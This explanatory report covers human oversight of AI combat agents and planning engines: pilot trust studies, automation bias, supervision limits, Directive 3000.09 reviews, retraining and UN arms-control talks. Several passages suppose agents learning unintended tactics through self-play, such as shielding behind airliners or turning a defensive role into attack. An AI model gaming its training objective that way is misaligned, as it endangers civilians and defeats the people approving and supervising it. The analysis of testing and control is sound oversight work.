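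The flights began before an agent was ready to fly the jets. According to Johns Hopkins APL, the test pilot sat in the back seat while another pilot, acting as the AI, flew the combat manoeuvres. This was a sensible way to develop the measurements, but a human pilot probably flies much as other pilots expect, so researchers can learn little from these flights about trust in an agent that attacks in a way nobody was taught.

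*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports the main published experiment. Nine pilots each took part in nine live-flight scenarios, supervising an agent in a dogfight while doing a mission-management task. The researchers measured the pilots' gaze, mental workload and task performance. They proposed three signs of trust that a computer could track during flight: how often the pilot switched the agent off, how much of the pilot's gaze went to checking on it, and how hard the pilot was working. They compared these with traditional questionnaires.

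The study measured trust but left it to later work to separate appropriate trust from over-trust and under-trust. A commander most needs that distinction, because the same behaviour can mean different things. A pilot who seldom looks up from the task may trust the agent, may be too busy to check it, or may have correctly concluded that it needs no watching. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the agent known faults in some flights and seeing whether the pilots checked it more.

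The bodily measures also need care. In Scielzo and Lin's simulator, the metal shell blocked much of the signal from the participants' wristbands. The surviving heart-rate data differed between moments that should have affected trust and the rest of the mission, but only by about 7% of the ordinary spread in the readings. Even if that average difference is real, it may be too small to show whether one pilot trusts one agent at a given moment.

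The Iowa group then tested a remedy, a system that helps pilots divide their attention between watching the agent and doing other work. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), partly funded by ACE, reports that during real combat manoeuvres with a simulated agent in control, pilots who had the aid performed their tasks better, trusted the agent more and had a lower workload. Better performance and lower workload are clearly good, but higher trust is good only if the agent deserved it, and would be harmful if the agent were faulty.

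The US Air Force Test Pilot School also hosted a trust event in simulators in January 2023, and DARPA planned to follow it with trust flights in the X-62A that year. The L-29s spent 30 days at Edwards Air Force Base supporting the school's Have Fortitude project on trust, according to DVIDS.

### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. In an error of commission, the person follows the machine's wrong advice. A supervisor on the loop is especially prone to errors of omission, because the agent carries on unless someone intervenes.

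*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the subject in a military setting. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answer. The survey described some advisers as more thoroughly tested than others.

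People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the adviser's described competence also made a difference. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make a supervisor worse, by giving them enough knowledge to feel confident but not enough to recognise the system's limits. But the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge and trained no one, so it can't show that a course would have this effect.

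The public may be a poor stand-in for officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. The cadets relied on the algorithm more appropriately. Military education may be the reason, but West Point also selects its students, and the 236 were the 45% of invited cadets who chose to complete the survey. They answered in about 12 minutes and were not under fire.

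Both experiments test how people judge and decide when they have a clear question and an adviser who speaks up. But a supervisor of an agent has to notice the problem first, which becomes harder the better the agent usually is. Lyell and Coiera, in a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, report that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

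*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment on senior officers' trust in AI for strategic decisions. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated descriptions that differed in several features at once, which lets a researcher estimate how much each feature matters. The method is good at finding what officers say would earn their trust, such as a certain kind of oversight, but it doesn't test how they behave when a system is failing. In an article for Brookings, Lushenko points out that distrust has drawbacks too, because users who doubt a system can take longer to approve targets.

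During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the deaths partly to failures in Patriot's automatic functions for tracking aircraft and telling friend from foe, and partly to established practice, which favoured the automatic settings. The operators were formally able to intervene, but their organisation had taught them to expect the system to be right.

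In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. A rule that supervisors should trust the machine less might have prevented the Patriot deaths, but it would have made the Vincennes error more likely. Both crews lacked a quick way to check which source was right in the case before them.

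### One pilot and several aircraft

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Prototypes from General Atomics and Anduril first flew in 2025. Scielzo and Lin cite the service's scientific advisers, who say that such aircraft should work out for themselves how to carry out the pilot's high-level orders, and so reduce the pilot's workload.

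Contractors have tried this division of labour on stand-in aircraft. The Operator Performance Laboratory (2024) describes tests with Lockheed Martin in which a "battle manager" aboard an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s. The L-29s worked together against two mock enemy jets, using simulated weapons. In a later demonstration, reported in May by the Operator Performance Laboratory (2026), one crewed aircraft commanded two stand-ins for CCAs from a tablet. The stand-ins took off, patrolled, engaged virtual threats and flew home under autonomous control. Lockheed says this shows how autonomy can cut pilots' workload, but the account includes no workload measurements.

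How many aircraft one person can supervise depends on how long each can be left alone. If an aircraft needs t seconds of attention and can then be left for n seconds, one person can supervise at most n/t + 1 of them. With 15 seconds of attention and 60 seconds alone, the limit is five. If the enemy appears and each aircraft now needs a decision every 30 seconds, n falls to 15 and the limit falls to two. A pilot who was comfortable with four aircraft on patrol is then overloaded when supervision matters most. These limits hold only if the aircraft need attention at different times. If four need a 15-second decision at once, the last one waits 45 seconds, which is most of the flight time of the missile in the earlier example.

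The pilot also has to remember where each aircraft is before deciding anything. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025), from the Bundeswehr University in Munich, measured this by asking a pilot during the mission where particular aircraft were and timing how long the pilot's eyes took to find them, then repeating the test with more drones. An air force could use the same measurement to set the size of a formation, instead of flying as many drones as the radio link or the budget allows.

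A pilot who supervises several aircraft and sees one fail may stop relying on the rest. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory told PsyPost that only laboratory studies had examined how this distrust spreads, so his team tested it with 13 experienced fighter pilots in a cockpit simulator. Each pilot supervised four CCAs, some of them unreliable. Doubting all four is a mistake if the problem is a damaged sensor on one aircraft, because the pilot then wastes the other three. But if all four run the same learned policy and one misjudges a new kind of decoy, the pilot ought to doubt them all.

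### When the link fails

A supervisor who loses the radio link can't see the aircraft or stop it. Even a partial failure breaks the last of the six steps, because if the pilot orders an attack to stop and hears nothing back, the pilot can't tell whether the order failed to arrive or the aircraft obeyed and its reply was lost.

The designers have to decide beforehand what the aircraft will do if it loses contact with its supervisor, and each option has a drawback. If it flies home, an enemy can end its mission just by jamming the link. If it circles and waits, it burns fuel and may be easy to find. If it continues its mission, it acts on increasingly old information. A truck driving at 30 miles an hour travels five miles in ten minutes, and by then the vehicle at its old position may be an ambulance.

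*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weapon that finishes an attack by itself after losing contact with its operator from one that is autonomous throughout an engagement. The distinction is useful because a person has chosen the target in the first case. It weakens with time because the situation may have changed since that person approved the attack.

A commander can set a time limit on approval to attack. Approval might cover one tracked target, inside a marked area, for two minutes, and only while the aircraft's own sensors still match the description. After that, the aircraft could keep flying, defend itself by manoeuvring and report what it sees, but not attack. A shorter limit makes jamming more effective, while a longer one leaves more room for error, so the right length depends on how fast the scene changes. Approval could last half an hour for an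 enemy warship alone in the open sea, but perhaps only a few seconds for a vehicle in a town.

### Supervisors as handlers

Nathan Gabriel Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, proposes that people who work with opaque systems see themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs, rather than as users of a tool. A handler can't explain what goes on in the dog's mind, and the dog may disobey. But because they have trained together, the handler can predict the dog's behavior well enough to know when to let it off the leash. Wood concludes that trust depends more on familiarity than on being able to see how a system works.

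The person who will supervise an agent would join the engineers while they are still training it. They would learn what data it trained on, see its mistakes and how the engineers corrected them, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they could refuse to use it where they expected it to go wrong. Afterwards they would help investigate failures and have a say in retraining. Wood also wants handlers to answer for what their systems do, which raises the question of legal responsibility.

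In close air combat, a supervisor is more like a dog handler than the usual image of a person ready to switch the system off, because the main decision is whether to release the agent in the first place. Trying to make the agent fail should also teach the supervisor some of the signs that distinguish a fault from a useful but unexpected tactic.

Wood acknowledges that the comparison fails in several ways. A dog's mistake affects one place, but an error in networked software can spread to many aircraft. Dogs err from fear or excitement, which a handler can see building, whereas an agent errs because of bad data, a programming fault or enemy deception. People can also grow too attached, as in a report he cites of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. He proposes pairing the handler with the software, which survives when the aircraft doesn't, though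 he expects the balance between closeness and detachment to remain a problem.

Retraining causes a problem that dog handlers don't have. Engineers changed ACE's agents daily, so what a supervisor learned about an agent one day might have been misleading the next, and the supervisor would have had no way of sensing the change. An air force that wanted supervisors to know their agents as well as handlers know their dogs would have to update the agents less often or give supervisors time with each new version. Either would slow the learning that makes the agents useful.

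Self-play also produces far more fights than anyone can watch. A handler would see a small sample, probably chosen because it was typical or interesting, and would know the agent only from situations that somebody thought to simulate. Wood accepts that even a handler who knows a system well can't be sure what it will do in a new situation. New situations are common in war, and the agent's most valuable tactics may first appear in them.

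He relies heavily on handlers' gut feelings, which he sees as a fast check when there is no time to study data. Experienced people do develop such feelings about machines, but they can be confident and wrong. An air force could test these feelings before trusting them by showing handlers the start of several hundred simulated fights and asking how likely the agent is to make a serious error in each. It could then compare their forecasts with what happened and with the forecasts of people who had never seen the agent. If the handlers did no better, their familiarity with the agent would have made them more confident without making their forecasts more accurate.

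## Who approves a system and who answers for it

An agent's handler may know its habits best, but other people decide whether an air force may use it. In the United States, testers, airworthiness engineers, lawyers and senior officials can have a say before a new weapon reaches a unit, and a commander then authorises it for a mission. They all need evidence of how the system behaves, which is hard to supply when nobody scripted that behaviour in advance.

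### From the test range to the mission

Testers normally compare what a weapon does with a specification. No specification can list the right manoeuvres for an agent that invents its own, so testers have to specify results and limits instead, such as how often it must win and how close it may fly. The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They require realistic tests against adaptive opponents and an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior".

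A scripted opponent therefore isn't enough, and even a good opponent may not bring out a rare behavior. Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one fight out of 2,000. Testers who run 1,000 fights have a 61% chance of never seeing it. If it appears, someone still has to notice one odd fight among a thousand.

For flight certification, engineers usually trace each requirement to the part of the software that meets it, and then to a test of that part. A trained neural network has no part that corresponds to a requirement such as "do not stall". In 2024, Colonel Valpiani of the Test Pilot School warned that aircraft controlled by machine learning had no route to flight certification, Breaking Defense reported.

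The publicly known change since then is mostly more flying. Agents have flown standard F-16s and made intercepts using a live infrared sensor. These were test flights, however, and a test team can rely on precautions such as a safety pilot. Certification for ordinary squadrons would have to be based on evidence about the agent itself or about a system that limits what it can do. Run-time assurance, in which a simple program can override the agent, is the most likely basis because engineers can verify that program. That certificate would cover whether the aircraft avoids the ground and stays in the permitted area, but not whether the agent's tactics are good.

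Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Department of Defense requires a legal review of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including modified ones.

To review an ordinary shell, lawyers need to know what injuries it causes and whether troops can aim it at a military target. If the system is an agent, they also need to know what it will choose to do. If opponents in a simulator hold fire when an airliner is close, an agent could learn through self-play to stay near airliners, even though no engineer asked for this. Using civilians as a shield is unlawful, but inspecting the aircraft and its missiles wouldn't reveal that the agent had learned to do it.

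A method of warfare is a way of using weapons, so some new tactics may need their own legal review. Self-play can produce tactics much faster than lawyers can review them. The practical alternative is to review the range of actions the system may take and have testers look for unlawful tactics as deliberately as they look for crashes.

Lawyers may also have less time for their reviews. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish each review within 10 days of receiving the required information, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a new version followed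 in November, so these terms may have changed. Ten days could be plenty for a radio jammer, but for software that works out its own way of attacking drones, it is reasonable only if the required information includes a good record of how the software behaves.

The commander's authorisation comes last and concerns a particular mission. Under Directive 3000.09, commanders must use a system in ways that fit its design, testing, operator training and approval, so they need to know where the agent was tested and against what. If testers flew it only against single fighters over the sea, sending it against four fighters over a city goes beyond the evidence, even if the paperwork is complete.

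### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons and situations.

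Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for leaving the phrase as ambiguous as before. Michael Horowitz, whose job at the Pentagon in 2022 was to update the directive, defends its flexibility in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying the drafters meant it to suit new technologies. In the same article, a Defense Department official claims that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive, but its text does not require this.

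Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish an attack within the area and time the commander intends or, if it can't, will stop or ask the operator. They also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need, but the department must now tell Congress about any waiver.

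These checks work fairly well for an agent that invents tactics, because the officials don't have to predict its manoeuvres. But many such agents would never undergo the checks. The table applies the directive's categories to some examples.

| System | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Engine that proposes plans to a staff | Not a weapon system | No, because the directive does not apply |
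| Agent that flies an unarmed aircraft | Unarmed platform | No, because the directive does not apply |
| Agent that flies an armed fighter but can attack only targets a person has selected | Semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Autonomous weapon for local defence | No |
| Agent that selects targets by itself and attacks them across a wide area | Autonomous weapon | Yes, twice |

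The categories depend on who selects the target, not who works out the tactics. An agent that invents every manoeuvre of an attack and tells the pilot when to fire could still count as semi-autonomous, as long as the pilot had selected the target.

The exemptions for defence could also cover systems that learn to attack first. A supervised weapon needs no senior review if its intended use is to defend an uncrewed aircraft against equipment, such as enemy drones. An agent with that job might learn in self-play that the best defence is to attack the drones before they come near. The engineers would still intend it for defence, but the officers using it would have a system that behaves more like an offensive weapon.

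Even when a person selects the target, it can become unclear what the system may attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical in which a brigade sends a drone swarm after a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. The directive lets an operator select a particular formation, but not a class as broad as one model of tank. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt the scattered tanks one by one, or whether the commander who approved the attack would answer for an unlawful strike that followed.

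The directive is less likely to cover planning engines, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems, but Just Security considers it unclear whether software that proposes courses of action falls under that exclusion. The exclusion is easy to apply to an engine that suggests which brigade should cross which river, but it would be much harder to apply if the engine's approved plans sent target coordinates straight to missile launchers.

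The department's general principles for AI cover planning engines, but they carry less force. For an October 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some meant to improve tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Officials on four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's guidelines, which are in a memo and are not binding. The office that helps teach those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

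A Senate defence bill would narrow this gap. NOTUS reports that it would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill does not define that phrase, and it had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS published its report.

Military doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026, which foresees AI starting actions while people monitor them. People would then be on the loop rather than in it. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

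The directive may also have changed. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The 2023 edition was still in force in late July, when Just Security described the update as pending, but the deadline fell in early September. Anyone who relies on the 2023 wording should check whether a new edition has replaced it. By law, the department must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days.

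### Software that changes after approval

Officials approve the version of a system that has been tested. If engineers change that version after the first operational tests, the Department of Defense requires enough new testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. A modified autonomous weapon needs another review by senior officials only if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those they approved before.

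The directive gives no measure of "substantially", and the amount of new code is a poor guide to how much a system's behaviour has changed. Retraining can alter every number in a network without visibly changing how the aircraft flies. After Lockheed Martin changed one term in its agents' reward, they went from getting behind opponents to attacking them from every side. Engineers could instead run the old and new versions through the same thousand situations and count how often they act differently. The department has a working group that can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but the service that owns the weapon has to request that advice.

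Freezing the software is the simplest way to keep an approval valid. Engineers stop all learning before the tests, and the unit receives the version that passed. Data from combat goes back to the engineers, who train and test a new version. If something goes wrong, investigators can rerun the same software. A frozen agent can still surprise its users, because it will encounter situations that the tests left out. The enemy also has until the next release to learn how the agent behaves, or to introduce a decoy that the agent has never encountered. For this reason, the directive requires the services to watch for changes in the environment as well as in the system.

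Officials could instead approve a limited amount of adaptation. The upper layer of Lockheed's dogfighting agent chose among three manoeuvring policies. Testers could examine all three and allow only the choice among them to change in service. Even when every part has been examined, though, there can be too many combinations to test. Twenty settings with five permitted values each have about 95 trillion, so a separate limit, such as run-time assurance, has to cover the untested ones. DISCORD's engine, which is meant to adapt during a battle, will need bounds of this kind if officials are to know what they have approved.

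Letting the software change freely and testing every new version requires the most resources. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes a serious error in fewer than one engagement in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 engagements without such an error. If engineers retrain the agent every week and the old results don't count, testers need about 156,000 engagements a year, which they can run in simulators but not with test aircraft.

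Using the same test repeatedly also makes it less reliable. If each faulty version has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, and engineers submit 20 of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them regularly.

For weapons, the most defensible choice at present is to freeze each version and run new tests before releasing it, because reviewers can repeat the tests. Planning engines can have more freedom as long as the staff has time to read the plans.

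### Arguments over human control

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the law of war, wants a binding treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The argument for banning unpredictable weapons is that a commander cannot judge whether an attack is proportionate without a fair idea of what the weapon will do.

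Whether such a ban would cover an agent trained by self-play depends on whether the agent's tactics must be predictable or only its effects. The agent's next turn may be unpredictable, but if it can attack only the aircraft that a pilot selected, inside a set area, its effects may be no harder to predict than those of a homing missile. A carefully worded treaty could therefore allow new tactics and still require predictable effects.

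States that consider existing law sufficient point out that it already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, whatever the weapon. They can also argue that requiring a fixed amount of human control might rule out machines that would spare civilians. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued in 2018 that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That may be true of only some weapons. Article 36 reviews could supply the evidence, but the treaty does not require states to publish them.

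Many supporters of new rules use the phrase "meaningful human control". According to Liu and Xu, the campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a fuller theory, based on an account of moral responsibility. Under that account, a person is responsible for an action only if the process that produces it recognises and responds to reasons for and against it, and that process is the person's own.

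On this view, a fast agent could be under meaningful human control without a person at the controls if it responded to the reasons its commander cares about, and if identifiable people accepted responsibility for how it makes decisions. The AlphaDogfight agents would probably have failed the first condition. They apparently had no penalty for collisions, so the risk of collision, which any pilot would take seriously, had no effect on them.

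Critics object that the phrase is too vague to apply. Liu and Xu cite Amoroso and Tamburrini, who found in 2020 that this vagueness hinders the phrase's direct use in policy or law, and note that the United States criticises it as subjective. The critics have a point about testing, because a tester can check whether an agent responds to a reason only after someone has thought to list it, and people are most likely to overlook unusual reasons.

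Wood and colleagues want researchers and policymakers to name the kind of system they mean rather than start with "AI" in general, because different systems have different problems. This would help with systems that generate their own tactics, since a rule that makes sense for a missile-carrying agent may be useless for an engine that only writes plans.

### The UN talks

States negotiate over autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

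In early September 2026, diplomats in Geneva worked on a draft set of rules. According to a Washington Post report relayed in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, the two countries had the requirements that systems work "predictably" and "reliably" removed from the draft, along with a requirement for a person to verify military targets that AI had identified. UNN's headline overstates the change, because no rule in force was relaxed. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian account of the same report, adds that the cuts took about 15 hours on the last day and that smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

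A government that wants tactics its enemies can't predict has reason to object to the word "predictably". The drafters could have met that objection by requiring a weapon's effects to be predictable to its users.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. About 100 countries had supported binding rules on a short timetable, and the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to negotiate a treaty failed.

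Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Anews reports that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations in October, but the Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote. The experts now have to produce a text, which is real progress after more than ten years of discussion, but one objecting state could keep it from becoming binding. An agreement limited to weapons that select and attack targets would also leave out most planning engines.

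### A plan with a flaw that nobody saw

Suppose a planning engine proposes to shut down an enemy air-defence radar by destroying the electrical substation that powers it. The plan needs two missiles instead of 12. The engine, which counts only people within range of the blast, estimates that no civilians will die. The substation isn't on any list of protected sites, and a military lawyer considers it a lawful target. The commander approves the plan after 15 minutes. The strike also cuts power to a hospital eight miles away, where the backup generator is broken, and 11 patients die.

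The designer wrote the estimate and knew what it left out, but did not know about this hospital and may not have expected officers to read the figure as a total. Labelling the figure "blast deaths only" would have taken almost no effort. Stopping a customer from using the engine for such targets would have been much harder. Anthropic, an American AI company, sought a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

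The tester could have found the flaw with one scenario in which a target also served civilians. Nobody can test every situation, but this omission is hard to excuse because armed forces have bombed power systems for decades. Running 500 scenarios would not have helped if the tester scored them all with the same blast model.

The approver probably saw a summary with a high pass rate and could have asked how the engine counted civilian deaths. But Directive 3000.09 does not require a senior official to ask, because the engine is not a weapon system. The approver may have been someone who cleared the software for a military network and was mainly looking for security holes.

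The commander could have asked what else the substation supplied, and a staff officer with a map of the power grid might have answered within minutes. The zero made the question seem already settled, which is how automation bias works. How much blame the commander deserves depends partly on the time available. Failing to ask would be careless with a day to plan, but much easier to forgive with enemy missiles on the way.

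The designer knew that the figure ignored power cuts, and the commander could have found out about the hospital. Together, they could have known enough to save the patients. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person seems fully to blame. Here, much of the gap comes from an ordinary failure to pass on information. An organisation can fix this by making a named person responsible for telling users what the engine leaves out.

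Liu and Xu argue that accountability has a clear framework when people can prove they met reasonable duties of control at the critical stage. That framework works if somebody failed in those duties, but in this case all four people might be able to show that they followed their procedures. A criminal court would probably not convict the commander of a crime that requires knowledge of the harm. The state would still be responsible under international law for what its armed forces did, and might owe compensation if the attack was unlawful.

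The Defense Department official quoted by NOTUS places responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the human operator and the chain of command, not on the software. The official is right to exclude software, because it can't be held responsible. But in this case, that position puts the burden on the people who knew least about how the engine produced its figure. The department's AI principles are fairer because they make its personnel responsible for developing and deploying AI as well as using it.

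Accountability also involves the person who maintains the data. NOTUS reports that during the war in Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The article does not establish that AI selected the school. A planning engine using the same data could have made the same mistake, and its designer and the commander might have had no reason to doubt the label.

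A human planner who overlooks a hospital makes one bad plan, but the engine would leave power cuts out of its estimates at every headquarters that used it. Once investigators had traced the first deaths to this omission, the designer would have to correct it and commanders could no longer rely on an estimate of zero. A second strike of the same kind would therefore be judged differently. But investigators could trace the deaths only if someone had kept a record of the software version, its data and the commander's reasons for approving the plan. Without that record, they might blame the broken generator, and other headquarters would go on trusting the engine's estimates.
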